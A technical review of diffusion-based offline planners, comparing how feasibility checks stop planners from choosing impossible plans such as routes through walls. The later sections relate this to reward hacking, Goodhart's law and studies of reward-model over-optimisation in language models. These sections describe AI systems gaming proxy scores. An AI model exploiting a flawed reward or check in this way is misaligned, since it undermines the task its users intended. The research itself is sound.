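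The table shows scores without and with each correction. The base planners differ, so the comparison is within each cell.

| Method | U-Maze | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 136.8 → 137.9 | 150.7 → 150.8 | 197.4 → 200.6 |
| STP's wall penalty | 158.5 → 159.3 | 175.4 → 176.9 | 181.9 → 215.1 |
| Restoration-gap guidance | 108.6 → 108.8 | 129.8 → 131.8 | 123.5 → 135.4 |
| LoMAP | 113.9 → 126.0 | 121.5 → 131.0 | 123.0 → 151.9 |

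All four methods gained most on the large maze, which has the most walls to cut through. LoMAP also reduced the mismatch between planned states and the simulator's true dynamics on all nine walking and running datasets, by 8% to 39%. In AntMaze, it raised Diffuser's average score from 13.3 to 34.2. It also raised the average from 55.3 to 86.7 for a two-level planner, which first plans a series of subgoals and then the movements between them. Without LoMAP, many of the subgoal routes went through walls.

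Balim, Li and Du (2026), in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, combine two diffusion models in a system called Model Predictive Diffuser (MPDiffuser). One is an ordinary planner that generates states and actions. The other is a dynamics model that generates only states, given the actions. At each noise level, the dynamics model first adjusts the planned states to fit the current actions, and the planner then adjusts both. The aim is to sample plans with probability proportional to

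p_planner(τ) · p_dynamics(τ)^λ

where p_dynamics is the product of the transition probabilities along the plan. With exact probabilities, a plan containing an impossible transition would never appear. The alternating updates only approximate this distribution, but they worked better than adding the two models' denoising directions in a single update. On three Hopper datasets, alternating averaged 102.4 and adding averaged 98.2, even with the best weighting.

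Adding the dynamics updates to the planner raised the average score from 82.7 to 84.9 on walking and running and from 57.2 to 67.0 on Kitchen. The updates also double the number of denoising steps, from 100 to 200 in one test, and the time per action, from 0.29 to 0.58 seconds. The extra computation does not explain the gain, because on three of the datasets the planner alone averaged 69.3 with 100 steps and 68.8 with 200, while MPDiffuser averaged 74.4.

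Balim and colleagues also compared MPDiffuser with D-MPC, which applies its dynamics model only after proposing actions. The task was to move a block to a target with a robot arm. Adding 10,000 trajectories of random movement to the dynamics models' training data raised MPDiffuser's success rate from 75% to 86% but left D-MPC's at 60%. Balim and colleagues argue that when a dynamics model only filters proposals, making it more accurate doesn't improve the proposals themselves. This is plausible, though the two systems differ in other ways.

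### Does a check make large N safe?

Balim and colleagues ranked whole plans instead of the actions ranked in the earlier sweeps over N, so infeasible plans could affect the result. Their test task was to balance a pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
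| Planner alone | 62 | 89 | 91 | 88 | 74 | 66 |
| MPDiffuser | 69 | 84 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| SafeDiffuser | 49 | 62 | 47 | 42 | 46 | 45 |

Without dynamics updates, success peaked at N = 8 and lost almost all of its gain by N = 64, whereas with them it levelled off and stayed high. Balim and colleagues attribute the decline to infeasible plans with high predicted returns, which a larger sample is more likely to contain. They did not count how often the planner chose such plans, but dynamics updates removed the decline, which supports their explanation. This result is the clearest evidence so far that improving feasibility can keep success from falling as N grows, although it comes from a single small task.

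SafeDiffuser moves planned states back inside the speed limit without ensuring that any action leads to them. The plan then respects the limit, but the pendulum may not follow it. SafeDiffuser's low success rates show why constraining the planned states is not enough by itself.

Lu and colleagues tried a similar stress test in Maze2D, raising the number of candidates, N, to 500 and plotting 100 example trajectories for each method. Some of the trajectories chosen by the critic alone crossed walls or left the maze. With SAGE, these failures largely disappeared and the routes remained varied. The test included no failure counts, returns or smaller N for comparison, so the plots confirm that the failure happens but don't show how quickly it grows with N.

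Lee and Choi did count wall crossings. For random pairs of start and goal in the large maze, they measured how often at least one of the sampled plans went through a wall. (One caption describes the figure as a share of plans, but the text and the growth with sample size fit a share of pairs.)

| Method | 10 plans | 20 plans | 30 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 50% | 62% | 66% |
| Guidance away from the walls | 49% | 54% | 61% |
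| LoMAP | 35% | 35% | 38% |

If every plan had the same chance of crossing a wall, Diffuser's 50% at ten plans would imply 75% at 20 and 88% at 30. The actual rise is slower, which means that infeasible plans are common for some pairs and rare for others. With LoMAP the figure hardly rises, so LoMAP probably still produces wall crossings regularly for about a third of pairs and almost never for the rest. Comparing more candidates would then add little risk for most pairs, but for that third the planner would still need a way to reject infeasible plans.

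Guiding paths away from the walls did little better than plain Diffuser, even though Lee and Choi supplied the walls' approximate positions. Wang and Tsuruoka's planner also had the wall positions and benefited greatly, perhaps because it used them differently. A gradient can push a path out of a wall on the nearest side, but small steps cannot turn a path through the wall into one that goes all the way around it. Selection can work as long as one of the candidate paths already goes around the wall.

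### Typical and feasible are different

The restoration gap and LoMAP both measure whether a plan resembles the recordings. Lee and colleagues got the best results by adding noise up to 90% of the way through the diffusion process. That much noise probably removes most of the original plan, so the restored plan is close to a fresh sample. A feasible plan along a rarely used corridor could then have a large gap because the model tends to restore it to a more common route. In Lee and Choi's plots, restoration-gap guidance removed many wall crossings but also left the remaining plans on fewer routes.

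LoMAP kept more variety, but Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying close to the recordings may prevent new behaviour. Projection can also fail to remove impossible plans, because the space it projects onto contains weighted sums of the chosen recordings. In the earlier pillar example, the average of routes on either side lies in this space even though it runs through the pillar. Choosing only the most similar recordings makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

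SAGE's energy comes closer to measuring feasibility, because it depends on where an action should lead rather than on how often that place appears in the data. If the predictor generalises correctly to the middle of an open room, an unrecorded shortcut through it gets a low energy. But predictors make larger errors in unfamiliar places, so rare but valid moves can still get a high energy.

Balim and colleagues' experiment with mismatched data shows how much this can lower scores. They combined a planner trained on a mixture of expert and medium-quality data with a dynamics model trained on a weaker agent's practice data. The weaker data covered more kinds of transitions but lacked the expert's fast movements. On Hopper, the score fell from 109.9 to 70.3, below the 98.2 that MPDiffuser achieved when both models used the weaker data. On HalfCheetah, it fell from 96.9 to 49.0. The expert's movements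 were feasible, since the expert had made them. Balim and colleagues suggest that the dynamics model pulled the plans back towards its own training data. They recommend training both models on compatible data, but an agent creates a similar mismatch when it improves on the behaviour in its recordings.

A dynamics model can also be too permissive if the environment changes. Balim and colleagues trained MPDiffuser on data from an undamaged simulated walking robot, then limited the torque in one ankle. MPDiffuser's score fell from 77.6 to 58.6, matching the planner without dynamics updates. With ranking, it fell to 51.0. The highest-scoring plans may have relied on movements that the damaged robot could no longer make. Fine-tuning the dynamics model on 100 new episodes raised the unranked score to 66.4, but collecting those episodes required running the robot again.

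### Exploiting the check

A learned feasibility score has errors of its own, and an optimiser can exploit them just as it exploits the critic's. Lee and colleagues saw this with restoration-gap guidance, where performance on the large maze fell as they increased the planning budget. They attribute the fall to plans that have a low predicted gap but are no more feasible.

Their remedy uses an *attribution map*, which estimates how much each transition in the plan contributes to the predicted gap. They assume that a bad plan should get its large gap from a sequence of transitions, so a single transition with an extreme contribution probably reflects an error in the gap predictor. They therefore add a penalty for abrupt changes along the map, and guidance then follows

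∇J(τ) − β ∇G(τ) − λ ∇‖∇M‖

where M is the attribution map and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. This raised the score on the large maze from 135.4 to 143.9. In the test with larger planning budgets, every positive λ they tried did better than λ = 0. Three ways of computing the map gave almost the same result, between 142.7 and 143.9.

The reasoning behind the penalty is less convincing than the results. A wall crossing is a brief flaw in an otherwise normal plan, and Lee and colleagues' own maps highlight the transitions that pass through walls. A contribution concentrated in a few transitions can therefore correctly indicate a flaw. The penalty may work mainly because it makes the guidance smoother, just as a steadier critic gradient helped in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

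A check used only for selection is harder to exploit, since the planner never follows its gradient. But the planner still chooses the plan with the best combined score, so an infeasible plan wins if the critic overrates it and its energy happens to be low. These two errors rarely coincide if they are independent, as in the toy case. But if the critic and the predictor were trained on recordings that show no collisions with a certain wall, both may treat the wall as open space, and the check then offers no protection against plans that pass through it.

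A stronger penalty does not solve this problem. Lu and colleagues found that a large λ made the planner choose predictable plans over those with high returns. At the extreme, the most predictable plan may be to stay still. Discarding too many candidates also lowered returns, because the filter removed good plans along with bad ones. If the filter kept every candidate, only the λE term separated feasible plans from infeasible ones.

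### Problems beyond the first few steps

SAGE checks only the first ten transitions, which can fail when the planner has to commit to a route early. Suppose the ball is at a junction. The left corridor ends at a thin wall after 40 steps, with the goal just behind it, and the right corridor reaches the goal in 100 steps. The critic scores plans through the wall higher, and the check does not affect them until the ball is within ten steps of the wall. The planner then rejects them and turns the ball back towards the junction. But after a step or two, the crossing is beyond the tenth transition again, and the planner chooses the plan through the wall again. The ball could go back and forth indefinitely.

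Checking 40 or more transitions would avoid this, but Lu and colleagues found that windows of 20 or more could reduce performance. The more likely of their two explanations seems to be that averaging hides a brief flaw. In a window of K transitions, one impossible transition adds 1/K of its error to the energy, while random variation in the average shrinks only as 1/√K if the steps are independent. Going from 10 transitions to 40 therefore halves the effect of a single wall crossing relative to that variation. Using the largest error instead of the average would avoid this, but then one noisy prediction could cause a good plan to be rejected. Their other explanation is that prediction errors build up over a longer window, but the formula starts each prediction from a planned state and not from the previous prediction, so errors do not feed into each other directly.

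The other methods evaluate the whole plan. Lee and colleagues found this important when they replaced the restoration gap with a discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded plans from generated ones. The discriminator could detect individual bad transitions but tended to miss problems with the overall route, and guidance with it scored 127.0 on the large maze, compared with 135.4 for the restoration gap. STP's wall penalty also covers the full route, since its maze plans extend over 480 time steps. This coverage and STP's access to the wall positions may both help explain why it gained so much more than SAGE on the large maze.

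Even a perfect check of every transition would miss some failures. A walking robot can lean so far forward that it will fall whatever it does next, although each movement up to that point is possible. If a plan ends just before the fall becomes visible, all of its transitions are feasible, and detecting the problem requires judging what can follow. Control theorists call a state *viable* if some course of action from it avoids failure. Lu and colleagues mention learned viability filters, proposed by Ioannidis and colleagues in 2025, as another kind of module for screening candidates.

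## How far does the comparison with reward hacking hold?

A planner that chooses a route through a wall gives its plan a high score but does badly at its task. AI safety researchers call a similar failure *reward hacking*. They have measured it mostly in language models, where a learned score for answers has the same role as the critic. Those experiments search through up to 60,000 candidates, far more than the planning experiments do, so they could show how planners would perform with more candidates. How well their results apply to planners depends on whether the two failures have the same cause.

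### A correct reward can still mislead a planner

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions in one fixed environment: the true reward and a proxy that the agent optimises. Let J(π) be policy π's true return and J̃(π) its return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

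so that switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes the true return worse. In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy pays only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. If the proxy pays for both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true order.

This definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of how often it visits each state and action, weighted by the reward there. Unless the same changes in visits increase both returns, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

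In the maze, however, the proxy and the true reward can be the same function, a penalty of 1 per time step, and two identical rewards are unhackable. The planner still predicts a return of −18 for the plan through the wall and −63 for the detour, when the true returns are about −100 and −63. These numbers satisfy the two inequalities if J̃ stands for the predicted return, but the error is in the predicted path, not in the reward assigned to each step. Skalse and colleagues' framework cannot represent this error because it defines a trajectory as a path that the dynamics allow.

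*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses *reward hacking* more loosely, to cover both cases where the reward is flawed and cases where glitches in the environment let an agent bypass the challenge. A policy trained in a learned dynamics model that wrongly lets it pass through walls resembles the second kind, and the remedy is similar, since it corrects what the agent can do instead of what it is rewarded for. But an agent that exploits a simulator glitch earns reward in that simulator, while an agent in the real maze gains nothing from a gap in the wall that exists only in the model's predictions.

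### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply?

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. As a result, the chosen option usually turns out worse than its measure suggested, an effect called the optimizer's curse. It is still better on average than a random choice, at least when the noise is normally distributed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to correct, because a Bayesian adjustment of the scores is enough.

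In the *extremal* form, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this can happen because the learned relationship was an approximation that was good enough for the observed cases, or because the true relationship itself changes. A critic that overrates a run slightly faster than any in its data could be an example of the first cause. The wall is an example of the second, because arriving early goes with a high return on every possible trip, but not when the planned arrival is impossible. More recordings of real trips would help with the faster run, but less with the wall, since no real trip passes through it.

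The *causal* form occurs when someone intervenes on the measure and breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by changing them. Guidance comes close to this because it can move the planned arrival earlier without opening a route, while in the recordings an open route causes both an early arrival and a high return. Generate-and-rank planning only selects among finished plans, and Manheim and Garrabrant classify the same mistake under selection as regressional or extremal.

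The *adversarial* form requires another agent that has its own goals and responds to the measure. An ordinary offline planner contains no such agent. Its generator imitates recordings, and its search only looks for high scores.

So critic exploitation is mainly extremal, with a regressional part that does little harm on its own. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation doesn't help the goal and *strong* when it harms it, and proves that which applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. In the earlier toy case, performance eventually fell to that of a random plan if infeasible plans were worth 0, and far below it if they were worth −5.

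### Over-optimising a reward model

A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring the harm from optimising against one takes many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

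They measured optimisation by the *KL divergence* from the starting policy, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them. For best-of-n this has a simple formula. If u is the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output, best-of-n makes that output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

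KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates | KL | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 1.71 |
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.28 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The formula is exact when no two outputs tie, as with continuous robot actions. Otherwise it gives an upper limit on the divergence. With two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact value levels off while the formula keeps rising.

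Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, relative to the starting policy, followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with n, a curve that peaks at 16 candidates would lose its entire gain only at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted those up to 60,000.

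Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues link the gap between the proxy's initial slope and α to the regressional form, and β mostly to the extremal form. If simple noise were the only problem, the gold score would never fall.

### What later measurements add

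The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the trained models' win rates well. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, much as a plan critic may rely on early arrival.

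In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a grader's score against a list of criteria. On medical questions from outside the training distribution, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much earlier decline in a legal-reasoning model. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points because the set is so small, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 points by the end of training. The reported KL at step 45 was only 0.007, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. If the 0.007 is an average per token, as is common in this kind of training, the total for a whole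 answer would be far larger.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. A gold model of 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters ranked as many as 8,192 answers. In their theory, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain over a random answer is at most

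σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. With a large budget and p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

The measured peaks grew roughly as the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse. For planners, this suggests that a larger dataset will raise the peak slowly. However, the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, and a critic that generalises well between similar plans could do better.

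### Do the planners' curves have the same shape?

Best-of-N with any frozen generator has the same KL, so Gao and colleagues' formula can be fitted to the earlier planning results. Least-squares fits to the gain over N = 1 give mixed results. For the planner without dynamics updates on Balim and colleagues' pendulum, where the critic ranked whole plans, the formula comes within about three percentage points of every success rate. It comes within four for the transitive critic on Cube-Double. For the IQL critic on the same task, it is 13 points too low at N = 2 and 10 points too high at N = 8, because success jumped with the second candidate and then fell only slightly. A curve with two free parameters can match many single-peaked results, so the good fits show a similar shape but not necessarily a common law.

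MolmoAct2 does not fit the pattern of improvement followed by decline, because its success had already collapsed at N = 4, with no sign of an initial rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites Khalaf and colleagues in describing this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their analysis also allows a steady gain or a steady loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds a fourth possibility, a decline followed by a recovery, and points out that an inaccurate proxy can be harmless. A proxy that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs perfectly.

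Repeated selection helps explain how choosing among only four candidates could do so much damage. A language model answering one question selects once, but a robot selects at every decision, and the KL divergence from the starting policy adds up over the episode. Best-of-4 selection at each of 20 decisions gives a total KL of 12.7. Reaching that total with a single selection would take about 900,000 candidates, far more than Gao and colleagues tested.

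A large total KL is not necessarily harmful, since repeated choices also produced the gain on Cube-Double. KL measures how far selection moves behaviour, but not in which direction. For a similar reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

Another difference is that a language model outputs exactly the text that its reward model scored, while a planner that ranks whole plans executes only one action from the imagined future it scored. The rest of that future may be impossible. Ranking single actions is closer to the language-model case, because the robot carries out the action that the critic scored.

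The planning experiments provide clearer evidence in one respect, because running a plan in a simulator and adding up the rewards gives its true return, while a gold model only stands in for people's judgements. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments also leave out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. A robot with a badly specified reward would have a similar gap between its reward and what people want, as well as an unreliable critic.

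Developers of language models can also collect new judgements on the optimised model's answers and retrain the proxy, whereas offline reinforcement learning allows no new data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh proxy, raises the final gold score by βd log k.

### Sampling pessimistically

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good an answer any method can select when it has only samples from a base model and an imperfect reward model. Two quantities decide the result. One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's own answers. The other is *coverage*,

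C = E[π*(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_ref is the base model, π* is the policy one would like to match, and the average is over answers y from π*. If a share q of the base model's answers is excellent, and π* draws only from those in the same proportions, then C = 1/q. A high C therefore means that good answers are rare.

In the worst case, every method loses at least ¼√(Cε²) compared with π*. Rare answers contribute little to ε², so a reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about them. If the good answers are equally rare, a selector cannot distinguish accurate high scores from mistaken ones.

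For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1 and π* as in the example, the loss is at most about

e^(−N/C) + √(Nε²)

leaving out constant factors. The first term is the risk that no good answer is among the candidates. The second reflects exploitation. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error by a factor of N. With ε = 0.01 and one answer in 20 excellent, this expression is smallest at about N = 90, where it equals 0.11. If only one answer in 1,000 is excellent, its minimum is 0.58, at about N = 2,200, which guarantees very little.

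Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the choice of the maximum with weighted sampling. From N samples, it calculates a threshold λ so that the weights

w(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β}

average 1, where r̂ is the reward model's score. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and outputs the first one it accepts. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. Then λ is 0.55, and the method samples from the top 45% of answers, making the highest-scoring ones about 4.5 times as likely as before. That limit stays the same however large N becomes, whereas best-of-500 can make an answer 500 times as likely. The cost is a lower score when the reward model is right, 0.85 on average here instead of 0.998.

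With a suitable β, the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible result, √(Cε²), and its upper bound does not grow with N.

The measured benefit was smaller than the theory might suggest. On school mathematics problems, with 8,192 candidates and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both methods gained 12% or 13%. Across the 12 combinations of problem set and reward model, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight, though the difference was often within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept N at its maximum, so tuning N might have narrowed the gap for best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic version of best-of-N, which draws on research into curiosity-driven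 exploration and tries to take advantage of the fact that real reward models' errors are not worst-case.

According to the theory, a few infeasible plans can do a lot of damage in planning. Suppose one generated plan in 100 crosses a wall, and the critic scores it at −18 instead of −100. With possible returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this error is 0.82. Even if the critic is perfect on all other plans, ε is then 0.082, and the second term of the best-of-N bound reaches 0.58 at N = 50. Held-out recordings would not reveal this error because they contain only real trips. Improving the generator helps by making good plans more common and by removing the plans responsible for most of the error.

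Pessimistic sampling might not have prevented MolmoAct2's collapse. Its guarantee covers only a single choice, and the limit of 4.5 in the example is about the same as for best-of-4. To keep any sequence of 20 choices from becoming more than 50 times as likely, each choice could raise an action's probability by at most 22%. Kim and colleagues similarly limit guidance one action chunk at a time, by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the steering applied.

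### Designs that cannot work

Offline design optimisation is a closer parallel to planning than language models are. An engineer has a fixed set of past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, each with a measured score. A network learns to predict the score, and an optimiser searches for a design with a higher predicted score. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) warns that when valid designs are a small fraction of all possible inputs, this search tends to find invalid designs that "fool" the network. As with infeasible plans, this can happen even when the goal is correct and the recorded scores are accurate, because the network has no examples of invalid designs.

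Their remedy resembles conservative Q-learning. During training, they start from recorded designs and take 50 steps in the direction that raises the network's prediction. Let μ be the resulting set of designs and D the recorded ones. The network f then minimises

α (E_μ[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)]) + ½ E_D[(f(x) − y)²]

where y is the measured score. The first part lowers predictions for the designs that the search finds and raises them for recorded designs. Since the right α depends on the scale of the scores, Trabucco and colleagues adjust it automatically to keep the average predicted advantage of μ over D below a chosen limit. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region that training has made conservative.

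Over seven tasks, search against the conservative model had a normalised average score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 against an ordinary network and 0.852 against an ensemble average. On one task, designing the body of a four-legged robot, search against the ordinary network reached 0.29, while the best recorded design scored 0.57. Search against the conservative model produced designs that scored higher than the best recorded design on every task.

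The conservative model brought no benefit on a task with DNA sequences eight letters long, scoring 0.945 against 0.977 for the ordinary search, a difference within the noise. There are only 65,536 such sequences, and all of them are valid. A large space with few recorded examples also seems to be enough for a search to go wrong, even when every design is valid. In another task, the design was the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller. Any set of weights gives a network that runs, yet the conservative model did about 1.3 times as well as the best earlier method.

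A plan critic could learn from its own optimiser's output in the same way, with guided plans in place of μ. This varies the earlier idea of adapting conservative Q-learning to plans, and it too would undervalue good shortcuts missing from the recordings. The design results may overstate the benefit for a planner, because a robot has to act on the plan it picks, while an engineer can often discard the failed designs and keep the best one. Each method's score above is for the best of the 128 designs it proposed, although Trabucco and colleagues also report the median.

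## Can the remedies be tuned without running plans in the environment?

Every remedy has at least one setting to choose: N for ranking, a strength for guidance, a weight for a penalty, or a threshold for a filter. In the earlier experiments, the best values varied widely, and a bad value could be worse than no remedy. Researchers usually find good values by running the agent in a simulator, which a hospital that has only its records cannot do. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most offline papers report results for the best settings found.

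### What the recordings can settle

Some settings are easy to choose offline. As *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, a user can hold out some recorded transitions and test how well a dynamics model or a copy of the behaviour policy predicts them. This test is enough to choose a network size, a learning rate or the length of training. No such test exists for a policy or a planner's N, because the resulting return depends on what happens after actions that may not be in the recordings.

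Held-out recordings can help set the threshold of a feasibility filter. They show how often the filter would reject real transitions, so a user could choose a threshold that rejects 5% of them. But they don't show how many impossible plans would pass.

A user who can recognise an impossible plan can also estimate how often the planner generates one. Suppose an engineer draws generated routes on a floor plan of the maze and counts the ones that cross a wall. If none of 300 routes does, the share of infeasible plans is below 1% with 95% confidence. With N = 50 candidates per decision, a share of 1% could still put an infeasible plan among the candidates in 39.5% of decisions. To lower that figure to 5%, the share must be about 0.1%, and confirming this takes about 3,000 routes with no crossings.

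### Why the critic cannot grade its own choices

If the planner is run on recorded states with several settings, the least cautious setting is always the one whose chosen plans get the highest average score from the critic. Adding candidates can never lower the highest score among them, and adding a filter or penalty can never raise the chosen plan's score, because without one the planner already picks the highest-scoring plan. Choosing the setting by this score therefore selects the largest N and no filter or penalty, whether the critic is good or bad.

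This argument no longer applies if each setting has its own critic, but the critics' scores can still be misleading. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task with different settings and three algorithms: behaviour cloning, CRR, and D4PG, which maximises the critic's score without keeping the policy near the data. The critics overestimated returns on every task. On some tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies received the highest scores but performed the worst.

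### Scoring the winner with a second critic

Suppose a user splits the recordings in half and trains a critic on each half. The first critic chooses a plan, and the second estimates its value. Their scores for plan i are

first critic: V_i + S_i + X_i

second critic: V_i + S_i + Y_i

where V_i is the true value, S_i is the error that both critics share, and X_i and Y_i are their separate errors. The choice of winner depends on X but not on Y, so the winner's Y averages zero. The second score is therefore too high only by the winner's shared error.

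Suppose the true value, the shared error and each critic's separate error are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. If the first critic picks the plan it scores highest out of 50, that score averages 2.25 × √3 = 3.90, with true value, shared error and the first critic's separate error each contributing 1.30. The second critic's score for the same plan averages 2.60, so using it instead halves the overestimate from 2.60 to 1.30.

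Training on separate halves of the data does not remove shared errors, because the same behaviour policy produced both halves and neither contains a trip through a wall.

This can ruin the choice of N. In the earlier toy case, one plan in a hundred is infeasible, with a true value of −5, and the planner picks an infeasible plan whenever one is among the N candidates. Suppose the second critic scores all feasible plans correctly. The table compares the second critic's average score for the chosen plan when it correctly scores infeasible plans at −5 and when it shares the first critic's mistake and scores them at +5.

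| N | True value of the winner | Second critic, mistake not shared | Second critic, mistake shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.70 |
| 50 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 3.34 |
| 500 | −4.95 | −4.95 | 4.99 |

A user who relied on the second critic would choose N = 8 if that critic did not share the mistake and N = 500 if it did.

### How published results chose their settings

Kim and colleagues chose N and the guidance strength by success rate on the benchmark, and the best strength for QGF ranged from 0.25 to 4 across suites. In a leave-one-task-out test, they chose the strength for each task using the other tasks in its suite. SmolVLA's success rate on LIBERO-10 then fell from 36.8% to 33.6% with AGF, and from 36.0% to 31.8% with QGF. The unguided model succeeded 33.6% of the time, so AGF lost its entire gain and QGF did slightly worse than no guidance. On the Goal suite, neither method's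 success rate fell.

Even this test is easier than the offline problem, since it uses measured success on nine of the ten tasks.

Kim and colleagues also report an upper bound: when the best strength was chosen separately for each task, AGF reached 42.0% on LIBERO-10, 8.4 points above the unguided model. Some of this gain probably comes from the optimizer's curse, which also applies to choosing settings. With 50 episodes per task and a success rate near one third, the standard error of each task's success rate is 6.7 points. If five strengths were equally good and their results independent, the top scorer would look about 7.8 points better than it was. The real bias should be smaller, because every strength was tested from the same starting conditions.

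Lin and colleagues treat N as the one parameter to tune. Unlike the penalty weights it replaces, N can be changed without retraining, but finding out whether a change helped still takes trial runs. With the IQL critic in AntMaze-Large, the N they chose by success rate was 16 for one goal, 2 for another and 1 for the other three, even though the maze, robot and recordings were the same for all five. Noise may explain some of the variation, but a user who had tuned N on one goal could not safely have reused it for the others.

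SAGE uses a single setting for all 18 tasks, which is closer to what an offline user could do. But Lu and colleagues measured benchmark performance in the sweeps that support this setting, so the results show that one setting can work across these tasks, not that a user could have found it offline. The penalty weight λ also has to scale with the rewards. If all rewards and predicted returns were ten times as large, λ would have to be too. Discarding the worst 20% of candidates works the same way at any reward scale.

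### Estimating the planner's return from recordings

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected. Paine and colleagues used a method called fitted Q-evaluation, which freezes the policy π and trains a new Q-function on the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The frozen policy picks the action in this target, so the target contains no maximum over the new Q-function's own estimates. The new function's errors therefore have less influence on which actions it evaluates.

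To evaluate a planner this way, a user could run it once at each recorded next state and store the chosen action. At MPDiffuser's 0.58 seconds per action, a million transitions would take about a week for each setting, although processing many states at once would be faster.

Like any Q-function, this one evaluates the action the agent executes, not the plan behind it, so a wall crossing late in the plan does not by itself inflate the estimate. But the planner eventually pushes the ball into the wall. If the recordings contain no such push, the Q-function has to extrapolate the push's value, and training spreads any error to the estimates for earlier positions in the corridor.

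In Paine and colleagues' experiments, fitted Q-evaluation greatly reduced the overestimates. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the estimated and true rankings of policies correlated above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained low. Paine and colleagues conclude that offline selection is achievable, especially with algorithms that stay close to the data.

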